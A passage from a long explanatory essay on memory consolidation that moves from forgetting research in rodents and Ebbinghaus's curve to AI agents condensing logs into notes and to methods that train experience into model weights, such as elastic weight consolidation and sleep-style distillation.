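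Guinea pigs and degus (small rodents from Chile) produce most of these neurons before birth, and their infants did not show the rapid forgetting of infant mice. When the researchers increased the production of new neurons after learning, these infants forgot too. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that new neurons cause forgetting. However, running did not affect a learned dislike of a taste, which does not depend on the hippocampus, and fear from stronger training survived better. *Memory processing by hippocampal adult-born neurons* adds that new neurons disrupt recent memories of frightening places but spare older ones, as one would expect if the older memories depend less on the hippocampus.

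Forgetting may depend less on the number of new neurons than on how much they rewire the circuit. *Engram neurons* cites experiments in which limiting the new cells' connections prevented forgetting, while increasing those connections caused more forgetting even without extra cells. Sleep may also change the circuit, if it weakens synapses as the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis proposes.

### When the engram survives but recall fails

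An animal that no longer responds to a cue may still have the memory. In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015) labelled the cells that were active while mice learned to fear a chamber where they received shocks, and made those cells sensitive to light. They then gave the mice a drug that blocks protein production. Back in the chamber, the mice behaved as if they had forgotten the shocks. But when the researchers shone light on the labelled cells, the mice froze in fear.

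In mice with normal memories, the labelled cells had stronger synapses and more dendritic spines, the small bumps through which a neuron receives many of its signals. The labelled cells in amnesic mice lacked these changes but still had their specific pattern of connections with other engram cells. Ryan and colleagues therefore proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses allow natural cues to reach it. In *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (2018), Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues call an engram silent if light can activate it but natural cues cannot.

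This means that in earlier experiments on cellular consolidation, blocking protein production soon after learning may have left animals with a stored memory they could not retrieve. Researchers had usually assumed that it stopped the brain from storing the memory. Nader's rats could also have kept a memory they could not retrieve, since their memory loss also came from blocking protein production.

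The evidence has limits too. Light makes many cells fire together in a way no natural cue does. Freezing shows that those cells can still produce fear, but it shows little about how much of the original experience they preserve. The amnesia also came from a drug, though later work extends the finding to natural forgetting. *Memory processing by hippocampal adult-born neurons* describes mice that forgot a fear from infancy and recovered it when researchers activated the original cells with light. This suggests that new neurons may cut off access to memories without overwriting them.

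Ryan suggests in *Where is the engram* that many memories lost to Alzheimer's disease, strokes or head injuries may also survive but be inaccessible. This is still a conjecture, because these conditions can kill the cells that hold an engram, whereas the drug in the mouse experiments did not.

### The forgetting curve

Whatever the mechanism, people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this on himself and published the results in 1885. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and recorded how much less time he needed to learn them again. Two simple formulas could describe such a curve:

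Exponential: R = a × e^(−kt)

Power law: R = a × t^(−b)

R is how much the person retains after time t, a sets the starting level, and k and b set the speed of forgetting. Under the exponential formula, a memory loses the same fraction of what remains each day. Under the power law, it loses the same fraction each time the delay doubles, so it loses the same fraction from day 1 to day 2 as from day 15 to day 30. The power law cannot hold when t is zero, because it gives an infinite value.

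The next table adjusts both formulas to match Ebbinghaus's results after one and two days and then extends them to later tests.

| Delay | Time Ebbinghaus saved | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 days | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 6 days | 25% | 13% | 20% |
| 31 days | 21% | 0.1% | 13% |

The exponential curve fits badly, and the power law is closer but still predicts too much forgetting. The better fit doesn't prove that every memory follows a power law, because memories that decay exponentially at different rates can produce a total that falls steeply and then flattens. Suppose half of a person's memories lose 50 per cent of their strength each day and the other half lose 1 per cent. Total strength falls by about a quarter on the first day, but after ten days almost all the remaining strength is in the durable half, so the total falls by only about 1 per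 cent a day.

In 1991, John Anderson and Lael Schooler proposed that the curve has this shape because people's need for information follows a similar curve. A memory system cannot make everything equally easy to find, so it should favour what the person is most likely to need. They looked for patterns of need in three records: the words in *New York Times* headlines, the words that adults spoke to young children, and the senders of Anderson's e-mail. For each, they calculated the odds that an item would appear on a given day, which is the probability that it would appear divided by the probability that it would not.

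The odds of an item appearing fell roughly as a power law of the time since it last appeared. A name in yesterday's headlines is much more likely to appear today than one last seen a week ago, but a name last seen 100 days ago is hardly more likely to appear than one last seen 107 days ago. Items that had appeared often were also more likely to appear again, just as people remember what they have practised often. If memory makes things available according to these odds, forgetting should follow a similar curve.

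The match is striking, but it does not show that memory evolved to track these odds. Headlines and e-mail are recent inventions, and the mixture of fast and slow decay gives a similar curve regardless of need. The argument also leaves out how much a memory matters when people need it. Someone may need to know which mushroom is poisonous only once in twenty years, but forgetting it could be fatal.

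### Does forgetting improve decisions?

Blake Richards and Paul Frankland, who both worked on the running-wheel experiment, argued in 2017 that the purpose of memory is to support good decisions, and that preserving the past is only a means to this. In their view, forgetting helps by reducing the influence of outdated information and by removing details that would otherwise make a person rely too heavily on a single experience.

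A calculation illustrates the first benefit. Suppose an animal found food on the left for nine days and has found it on the right for the last three. If every day counts equally, the evidence favors the left by nine to three. If each day counts half as much as the day after it, the evidence favors the right by 1.75 to about 0.25. But at the same rate of forgetting, a single day on the right after nine on the left would be just enough to favor the right. How fast an animal should forget therefore depends on how often its world really changes.

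Some experimental evidence supports the first benefit. Evans, Terstege and colleagues (2022), in *Neurogenesis mediated plasticity is associated with reduced neuronal activity in CA1*, note that forgetting caused by new neurons can make new learning easier. Shuai's fly results fit too, since Rac became active quickly when a new lesson contradicted an old one.

The evidence for the second benefit is weaker. People tend to keep the gist of an event after its details fade, but this does not show that losing the details improved the gist. A brain could also gain this benefit without forgetting the episode if it limited what it consolidates, as Sun and colleagues' model does.

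Not all forgetting is so selective. The running mice lost their fear of a chamber where they had been shocked, although nothing had happened since to suggest that it was now safe. Forgetting may still help on average, but Richards and Frankland's account does not imply that everything an animal forgets was useless or wrong.

### Erased, weakened and unreachable memories

An animal that fails one memory test could be in any of three states, and researchers need further tests to tell them apart.

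| State of the memory | What remains | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | None of the changes that stored it | Other cues and direct stimulation fail, relearning is no faster, and the synapses have returned to their earlier state |
| Weakened | Some of those changes | Recall is partial, or relearning is faster than learning was the first time |
| Unreachable | Enough for recall, but the usual cues do not activate it | A different cue, a different state of the body or direct stimulation brings it back |

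These states can overlap. The amnesic mice had engram cells with weak synapses, which is probably why ordinary cues did not retrieve the memory.

Erasure is the hardest of the three to establish. One successful cue proves that a memory survived, but however many cues fail, another might have worked. The rats that French describes appear to show erasure, since they had to relearn a feeding delay from scratch. But without a way to find and stimulate the original cells, researchers could not rule out a silent engram.

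## What happens when AI agents condense their experience into notes?

Researchers have to infer what a rat remembers, but an AI agent's software can log everything the agent saw and did, so they can compare the log with the agent's later notes. This comparison matters because many agents now learn by textual consolidation, in which a language model rewrites raw episodes into shorter notes or lessons. In 2026 Anthropic reported that reviewing old logs between sessions can correct an agent's notes. The same year, a university group reported that constant rewriting can make an agent perform worse than it would with no notes.

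### From log to lesson

Suppose a customer of the shop can't find a parcel that the courier's tracking page lists as delivered. After some searching, the agent finds out that the courier left it at a pickup point. Textual consolidation then takes five steps.

1. Log: the software records the whole exchange, including the courier's name and the pages the agent looked at.
2. Select: the agent, or a separate program, picks out what may be useful again.
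3. Rewrite: a language model turns this into a short note, such as "If a delivered parcel is missing, check the pickup point."
4. Store: the software saves the note, perhaps merging it with older ones.
5. Retrieve: in a later session, the agent finds the note by searching, or the software loads it automatically.

The note saves the agent from repeating the search, but it leaves out the courier's name. As a result, the agent may send customers whose courier never uses pickup points to look in the wrong place. The error occurs at the third step but causes no harm until the fifth.

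Early systems wrote their notes soon after each attempt. In Reflexion (Noah Shinn and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote about what had gone wrong and read its notes before trying again. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists many successors, including libraries of skills and "playbooks" that a model keeps revising.

In 2025 researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed sleep-time compute, which moves some of this work into idle time. A model that thinks at length after receiving a question is slow and expensive, so they had it work on the available text beforehand. The shop's agent could work out overnight which delayed orders qualify for compensation, then answer quickly when customers ask in the morning. The preparation is wasted if customers ask about something else.

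Anthropic applied a similar idea to memory with "dreaming", a feature for Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents built on Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that the feature was announced on 6 May 2026. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming is a scheduled process that reads past sessions and the memory store, looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the notes. Developers can let it change memory automatically or review the changes first. *Claude Managed Agents*, a third-party guide, says the process writes a new memory store and leaves the old one unchanged. Workshop notes from A2X describe a coordinating program that assigns one agent to each past session to check facts and add dates.

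Anthropic also reports that Harvey, a legal software company, found in its own tests that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold. The announcement gives no starting rate and no comparison with agents that kept notes without dreaming, so it is unclear how much dreaming contributed.

### What Anthropic's agents wrote down

In November Anthropic published a fuller set of experiments in *The components of agent memory* (2026). Two accounts describe the results in detail, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) in Chinese and 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026) in Korean.

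Anthropic divides an agent's memory into four layers. Transcripts are the full record of past sessions. Notes contain what the agent judged important. The third layer holds more organised forms, such as a wiki that links related notes. The top layer is a short text that the software puts into the agent's context at the start of every session. The agent doesn't have to search for this text, or even know that it exists, but a mistake in it affects every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file.

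An agent that takes notes as it works has to guess what it will need later. Anthropic tested this with a series of questions about a database. After each answer, the agent learned the correct one and could write a note. Each question began a new session, and only the notes carried over. 박정환 reports that memory raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838, and Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833.

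Older models made poorer use of memory. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses and read its notes before fewer than half of the questions. Its score nearly doubled when the researchers told it to read its notes first and test its guesses. Stronger models did better with less instruction. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, the models lost most of the benefit of memory.

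Anthropic also had Claude models play *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which players earn badges as they progress. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. Fable 5 had written nine files in two folders, plus a summary file at the top, and earned four.

Sonnet 3.7 recorded every battle, item and character. The records kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time on them. In one stretch of 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without making a move. Fable 5 left out anything the screen would show, such as how much money it had, and kept plans, routes and rules it had worked out. Opus 5.5 took a similar approach and finished the game.

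Sonnet 3.7 is a much older model, though, and Fable 5 would probably have got further even with equally bad notes. The comparison shows how note-taking has changed between generations of models, but not how many of the badges were due to that change. Not all of Fable 5's rules were well founded, either, and it based one on a single success. After failing seven times to catch an easy creature, it changed the rhythm of its button presses and caught it, so it made a rule of doing this after three failures.

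### A wrong note about a mountain

The best evidence for dreaming comes from a mistake in the same game. Players have to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east. A ledge near the entrance drops them back onto the road they came by. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark, but wrote in its notes that the building was on the eastern side of the mountain when it was on the western side. So when Claude left the building, it recorded that it had already crossed the mountain, then walked on and fell off the ledge.

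机器之心 reports that Claude fell three times with this note in its memory, retreated to an earlier city, and never reached Cerulean City on the far side of the mountain. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same notes. Claude compared them with the transcripts, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected version, it returned to the mountain, crossed it and reached the city.

This is one error in one game, so it doesn't show how many other errors dreaming would miss or how often dreaming introduces new ones. But it does involve a check against the original event, which the experiments on sleeping brains did not reveal. Claude could make this check because it had a record of what had been on the screen.

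### A wiki and a search tool

For a larger test, Anthropic used about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. Agents running Opus 5 built a wiki about the files over 128 sessions. In each session, they picked up from the last, adding pages, merging duplicates and checking statements against the files. The researchers then asked 25 questions and graded the answers against a list of criteria.

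With the wiki alone, answers met 13 per cent of the criteria after two building sessions and 48 per cent after 128. Searching the files without a wiki reached 53 per cent. Agents that had both reached 61 per cent and used about 20,000 fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question. Building the wiki over 128 sessions also uses tokens, so there is a net saving only if people ask a lot of questions.

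So even a wiki that agents had revised many times could not replace the files it described, and it was most useful as a guide to them. In another test, on company mergers, more than half of the 24 questions required information from several documents. Agents with a wiki scored 87 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for agents with search alone. The wiki made no clear difference where a single document usually contained the answer. In one case, Claude wrote a wiki that was longer than the documents, at 1.77 times their length.

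### When rewriting makes memory worse

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the rewriting itself does damage. An agent that learns from bad experience will write bad lessons, so they supplied good experience. In their main test, a set of puzzles, the model sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and has to write a program that follows the same rule.

Researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, then gave it correct solutions to those puzzles and had it condense them into lessons. When it condensed all the solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of this process. When it instead updated its lessons after each puzzle, its success rate had fallen to about 53 per cent by the tenth round.

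The puzzles were chosen because the model had just solved them, and some of those successes may have been lucky, which could exaggerate a later fall. But luck would have affected both versions, and one stayed at 100 per cent. The researchers also ran the experiment ten times on a wider set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 after one round of updates and 38.5 after ten. Only the first drop is small enough to be chance. By the tenth round, 13 puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs, although GPT-5.4 had solved each at least once without memory.

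GPT-5.4 had to follow a fixed procedure in these tests. In another experiment, the researchers gave a coding agent full control of its memory, so it could inspect, correct and delete entries. They ran this experiment with four models, each at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
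| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved and then declined, and only Sonnet 5 finished above its score without memory. The table probably overstates the decline somewhat, because the best of several measurements will usually be higher than the last one even if nothing has changed. If the test had 50 puzzles, as some of the group's other tests did, GPT-5.5's 12-point fall would be a difference of six puzzles. Falls of 22 points are harder to explain this way.

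To check whether the length of the memory had distracted the models, the researchers padded the text that a model had to read to about 790,000 tokens. Accuracy changed by less than four points.

### Keeping the episodes

If condensing loses information, an agent might do better with the episodes themselves. The researchers tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Some agents had a summary of each past episode in their context. Others had lessons that one of three published methods had condensed from such episodes. The summaries were not completely raw records, but each described only one episode.

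| Model | No memory | Separate records | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 81% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% | 81% |

The separate records scored at least 11 points higher in every row. In AppWorld, however, where agents carry out tasks with simulated apps, Haiku 4.5 scored 74 per cent with lessons from ACE and at most 70 per cent with records. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the records are a strong competitor, and that anyone who proposes a new way of condensing episodes should compare it with keeping the episodes.

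On the grid puzzles, agents could also choose at each step whether to keep an episode, delete one, or condense some into a lesson. They mostly kept episodes and wrote few lessons, and they generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to condense everything. They did no worse without the option to write lessons, but when the episodes were removed and only the lessons remained, accuracy fell back to about where it had been without memory.

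In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post for the software company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) goes further, arguing that an agent should search its own event logs and condense them only once it has a question to answer. Kumar reports that dreaming added nothing to this approach with strong models. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result that adding a wiki to search raised the score by eight points. Perhaps a guide helps more with a collection of 350,000 files than with one agent's history.

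### How good lessons go bad

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. One is that models group the wrong episodes together. The grid puzzles came in six types, and agents that had to condense every batch of eight often merged puzzles of different types into one lesson. Agents that could keep episodes eventually collected examples of all six types, but only after seeing 568 puzzles.

Another problem is that a note can leave out the conditions under which a lesson applies, as the note about the missing parcel did. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science, one agent stored the lesson that changing a substance's state may require a lighter, a fire or an oven, which is poor advice for freezing water. Over a sequence of 15 science tasks, the agent recorded overgeneral lessons at about five times the rate when it kept extending one memory as when it built a new memory for each task.

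Lessons can also become too narrow. When agents repeatedly saw only one type of puzzle, their lessons came to describe those particular puzzles. The agents could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

A single bad lesson can hurt an agent's performance. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent had condensed its experience into eight procedures. One was to keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable". With all eight procedures, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 7 of 50 shopping tasks and turned the page 421 times. After the researchers deleted that procedure, the model succeeded in 14 and turned the page 181 times. GPT-5 mini also improved, from 18 successes to 23, though a difference that small could be chance. Because the procedure was ordinary text, the researchers could read it, find the flaw and remove it.

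To find out which part of an update causes the harm, they also had GPT-5.4 condense the same puzzles one at a time, in the same order, under different restrictions.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
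| Keep the episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The researchers' figures don't clearly support their claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting added about 7 points by itself, and hiding the old lessons added another 20. Letting a model's earlier lessons influence the next one therefore seems at least as harmful as letting it edit them. Being able to delete lessons helped, which fits the result from the simulated shop. Even the best version with lessons fell almost 7 points short of the episodes, so some information must be lost when a model first condenses an episode.

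### Can both findings be right?

Better models write better notes, as the database test shows, but model quality probably doesn't fully explain the difference between Anthropic's results and those of Zhang and colleagues. Both sets of experiments used Sonnet 5, and in the longer one its score rose and then fell. If Zhang and colleagues had stopped at its best score, they would have reported a gain of 18 points. Some of Anthropic's gains may reflect the same early rise.

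The tasks also differ in how easily their notes can be checked. Claude's note about the Pokémon Center was a claim about one place, so a single passage in the transcript could refute it. A lesson about how to solve a class of puzzles is harder to check, because it may fit every episode in the log and still fail on the next puzzle.

Access to the originals probably matters most, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's agents revised one another's wiki pages over 128 sessions, and the wiki's score rose from 13 to 48 per cent, even though the process looks a lot like the repeated rewriting that ruined the puzzle lessons. The wiki agents could check any page against the files. When GPT-5.4 updated its lessons after each puzzle, it had the correct solution to the current puzzle, but its only record of earlier puzzles was its own lessons.

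In a simulated company purchase run by Anthropic, several agents also overwrote one another's work while entering contract terms into one shared table. 机器之心 reports that a briefing based on the resulting wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. The researchers had Claude reflect on the failure and revise the instructions so that each contract had its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word. Coverage improved. The puzzle experiments point to a similar remedy of storing separate items separately and preserving the original wording.

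A direct test would have one agent consolidate the same logs at different intervals, with and without the chance to reread older episodes.

### The case for waiting

A single large update worked better on the household chores as well as on the 19 puzzles. Condensing the whole pool of chore episodes at once beat a stream of small updates by 17 to 38 points, and condensing each type of chore separately worked better still. A model can work out what episodes have in common when it sees many of them together. If it sees only a few at a time, it has to guess early, and the guess affects how it reads the next batch.

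These reasons all concern performance, so even a developer with no interest in oversight would do well to keep the episodes, let them accumulate, and condense them in batches. This creates a delay before new lessons affect the agent, during which a person could examine them. Judging only by these experiments, the delay would do little harm to performance and might even improve it.

The agent does have to wait for consolidation before its notes include new lessons. If consolidation runs at night and the courier moves its pickup point in the morning, the agent could spend the day sending people to the old one. It could avoid many of these mistakes by reading the day's episodes directly.

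Scale is a bigger difficulty. Nineteen puzzles fit into one update, but a year of the shop's conversations would not, and new ones arrive every day, so the shop would have to consolidate repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that delaying consolidation narrows the gap between lessons and episodes without closing it. They also accept that an agent cannot accumulate episodes forever, because the history grows without limit and is hard to apply to new combinations of problems. But while the shop keeps its episodes, each consolidation can start from them instead of from the previous summary.

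## How can a model move experience into its weights?

The shop's notes and conversations help its agent only when the software finds the right ones and the model reads them. Parametric consolidation avoids this retrieval step by training what the agent has learned into the model's weights or an adapter. The shop could then delete its note about missing parcels, and the agent would still check the pickup point. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described language models as largely static once deployed, with knowledge that stops at a fixed date. The experimental systems below try to change this. Each needs a way to protect what the model already knows, because training on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting.

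### Replaying old examples

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes earlier examples into the new training. *Continual Sequence Modeling With Predictive Coding* distinguishes two versions. In rehearsal, developers save some of the earlier examples, while in generative replay they train a model of the earlier tasks to produce imitations as needed.

Rehearsal methods, which save examples, usually beat methods that don't, according to *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026). But the saved examples take up space, they may contain private information, and a small sample may not represent everything the model learned. For the shop, rehearsal would mean keeping customers' conversations for as long as it trains the model. Generative replay avoids storing conversations, but the model also trains on any mistakes in the generated examples.

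### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation does without old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, were looking for an alternative to replay because they expected its storage to grow with the number of tasks. They borrowed an idea from cellular consolidation, in which the synapses that hold a skill become harder to change. After a network has learned task A, their method trains it on task B by minimising this quantity:

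L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B(θ) is the network's error on task B when its weights are θ. The rest is a penalty summed over all the weights. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of training on A. Fᵢ measures how important that weight is to A, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

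The three-input unit from the discussion of catastrophic forgetting shows how this helps. After learning A, its weights were (0.5, 0.5, 0). The third weight has no effect on the answer to A, so its importance is 0, while the other two have an importance of 1. Ordinary training on B damaged the answer to A, but training with the penalty ends at (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which gives the correct answers to both A and B.

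The method can also miss a solution, because it attaches a separate spring to each weight. Suppose B were (0, 1, 0), still with a correct answer of 0. The weights (1, 0, 0) would answer both inputs correctly, but reaching them requires moving two important weights together, which the springs resist. With λ at 1, training stops at (0.5, 0.25, 0), and both answers are wrong by 0.25. Replaying A alongside B would find the correct weights.

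Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. Ordinary training on later tasks quickly ruined performance on the first. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task better but left the network unable to learn the second one properly. When the penalty was larger for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks, the network could learn many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors.

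They also trained an agent on ten Atari video games, switching between games at intervals. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. Without the penalty, the agent never learned more than one game, and its total score stayed below 1. With it, the agent learned several. This agent also used replay within each game, so the two methods worked together over different lengths of time.

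### What later work found

A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting but makes new tasks slightly harder to learn. However, each new task adds more constraints on the weights. *NORACL* (2026) derives that, in a simplified network of fixed size, the share of new information the network can store falls as a power law of the number of tasks.

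Liu and Chang found another problem in how programs usually calculate importance. The programs estimate it from how strongly the remaining errors on the old task would change each weight. A well-trained network makes hardly any errors, so its most useful weights can look unimportant. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, the error term in the formula is 0.4², or 0.16. If it is 99 per cent sure, the term is 0.01², or 0.0001, which makes the spring holding the weight in place 1,600 times weaker. Liu and Chang fix this by reversing the sign of the network's output scores while they calculate importance, so that confident correct answers produce large values.

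*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) traces the problem to a more general cause and proposes a repair that works beyond classification. Both the original method and this repair calculate importance once, after the earlier tasks, and then keep it fixed.

Even a perfect version would leave what the network learned from B mixed with what it learned from A, so developers could remove B only by restoring an earlier copy.

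### Google's sleep method

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) compare today's language models to people who, like H.M., cannot form new long-term memories, because nothing passes from a model's context into its weights. Their remedy builds on *Introducing Nested Learning*, in which two of them (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) treated a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another.

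The model contains a chain of blocks, each updating its weights at its own interval. If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the faster block changes ten times for each change in the slower one. The faster block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. Before each of its updates, the model therefore goes to "sleep": it stops taking in new information and copies the faster block's knowledge into the slower one in three steps.

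1. Compute: the software calculates the faster block's new weights but does not apply them.
2. Consolidate: it adds a small new component, called an expert, to the slower block, and trains only that component. All the other weights stay frozen.
3. Update: it applies the new weights to the faster block, clears out the experts that the faster block had collected from earlier sleeps, and switches on the new expert.

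The expert is small because it is low-rank, which means it is stored as two thin grids of numbers instead of one large square grid. A 4,000 by 4,000 grid contains 16 million numbers. Multiplying a 4,000 by 8 grid by an 8 by 4,000 grid produces a grid of the same size, but the two thin grids contain only 64,000 numbers in total. Many adapters use the same method.

The second step relies on distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher is the model before the update. The student already has the faster block's new weights and cleared experts, plus the untrained expert in the slower block. Training continues until the student's output resembles the teacher's, so the new expert has to learn whatever the update would otherwise have erased. Behrouz and colleagues have the software calculate the new weights before applying them so that they can build the student.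 They don't propose that anyone examine the update during this delay.

Since the model receives no outside data while it sleeps, the teacher writes the training text. The student first learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each word. It then continues passages the teacher wrote and is rewarded for matching the meaning and wording of the original.

### Learning from dreams

After consolidation, the model enters a stage that Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming. The model reads some material and writes practice data based on it. Meanwhile, the software activates randomly chosen experts to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software discards most of the dreams and keeps those that would change the model most, plus a few random ones. It then trains a separate copy of the model on each kept dream. If the copy does better on a test task, the model receives a reward for writing that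 dream, so it gradually learns to write more useful ones.

The clearest results come from a test of learning new facts, in which the model trained on passages from an encyclopedia-style dataset and then answered questions without seeing the passages. SEAL, the strongest competing method, also has the model write its own training data.

| Method | Correct after learning one passage | Correct after learning 200 passages |
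|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the facts without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep with two levels of memory | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without the dreaming stage | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Dreaming accounts for most of the improvement. Consolidation alone beats ordinary training by only 2 to 4 points, and the complete method beats SEAL by 1 to 3 points. The model therefore learned mostly from text it wrote itself, though that text was based on the passages.

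Consolidation mattered more when the model had to learn several things in turn. In one test, it learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in its training data. A model that relied only on its context did well on each language separately but lost most of its ability when it learned one after the other. With three stages of consolidation, the model did almost as well on both as when it learned each separately. The method also beat elastic weight consolidation at learning new categories of text, including customers' banking questions.

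Other results are less impressive than they look. On a set of visual puzzles, the method succeeded 80 per cent of the time and SEAL 72.5 per cent. But the test had only eight puzzles with five dreams each, so the method succeeded 32 times out of 40 and SEAL 29. Behrouz and colleagues had also left out puzzles that were unsolvable under standard settings. On mathematics competition problems, the method beat the best alternative by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

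The model stayed accurate in tests of finding facts in texts of up to 10 million tokens, but only after training on that kind of test. Each training step takes about four times as long as in ordinary training, but the model reached the same mathematics scores in about a quarter of the total time.

### Can developers remove what the model learned in its sleep?

The new expert starts out as a separate component, so developers could in principle switch it off. But the same sleep changes the faster block's own weights and clears its old experts. Switching off the new expert would not undo either change, so the model would lose the new memory without returning to its earlier state.

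The expert is also temporary. When the slower block reaches its own update, it may have collected ten experts. The software distils the block's knowledge into one new expert in a still slower block, then clears the old ones. If the shop discovered the refund habit after that, there would no longer be a separate part that held only the week in which the agent learned it.

Another method called sleep works on a shorter timescale. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), the model makes repeated passes over its context to compress it into "fast weights", which change as the model reads, and then deletes the text. Longer sleep helped the model reason about the deleted material. According to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), the model sleeps whenever its context reaches a set length, whether or not it has learned anything worth keeping. The result is closer to a compressed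 context than to a lasting change in the model's knowledge.

### Writing an adapter in one pass

Training takes time, and CLAM, a system from the University of Maryland, avoids doing any after a conversation. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, trained a second network, once and in advance, to write adapters for a language model. It reads the model's internal activity during each session and updates a summary of fixed size, made up of several slots. Each slot changes roughly as follows:

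new summary = (1 − g) × old summary + g × contribution of the latest session

This has the same form as the running average in McClelland and colleagues' rule for connections between cells, with g in place of the learning rate. But in CLAM the network sets g separately for each slot and session, so one slot can keep a stable fact while another takes in new information. The network then turns the summary into an adapter in a single pass. CLAM took about 10 seconds to build the memory of a conversation, compared with 200 seconds for Mem0, a system that extracts facts as text.

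To train the network, Suri and Manocha generated about 900,000 histories of fictional people. A teacher answered questions with access to the whole history, and the language model had to give the same answers using only the adapter. The finished system gives the model both the adapter and a search tool that finds relevant passages from past sessions. The next table shows the results on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations.

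| Language model | Adapter only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 21.9% | 40.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.0% | 40.6% | 51.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 47.7% | 55.3% |

Search with the adapter scored 7 to 11 points higher than search alone. The gain was largest, at 12 to 15 points, on questions where search had failed to find the evidence. When the researchers supplied exactly the right passages, the adapter still added about 5 points with two of the models but nothing with the third.

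On LongMemEval-S, a second test with longer histories, the adapter added 2 to 6 points, and none of these gains was clearly larger than chance. By itself, the adapter correctly answered about one question in five on the first test and one in seven on the second, so it can supplement the conversations but not replace them.

CLAM stores the change in a separate adapter and never alters the language model's own weights. Each history has one adapter of about 7 megabytes, which the shop could delete. But the adapter blends all the sessions, so the shop couldn't remove only the conversation about the lamp. It would have to build a new adapter from the other sessions, which would be quick if it had kept them.

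### Learning from a document and then removing it

A model often performs better with a helpful document in its context but loses the benefit when the document is removed. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and two Chinese universities, describes a system designed to make the benefit last. The model writes questions for which the document might be useful and answers them with the document in view. Cortex then trains an adapter so that the model gives similar answers without the document.

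They also built a set of tests covering five kinds of material: lessons from an agent's experience, instructions for new programming tools, personality traits, topics the model should refuse to discuss, and corrected facts. They measure success in two ways:

consolidation rate = (score after training − score before) ÷ (score with the document − score before)

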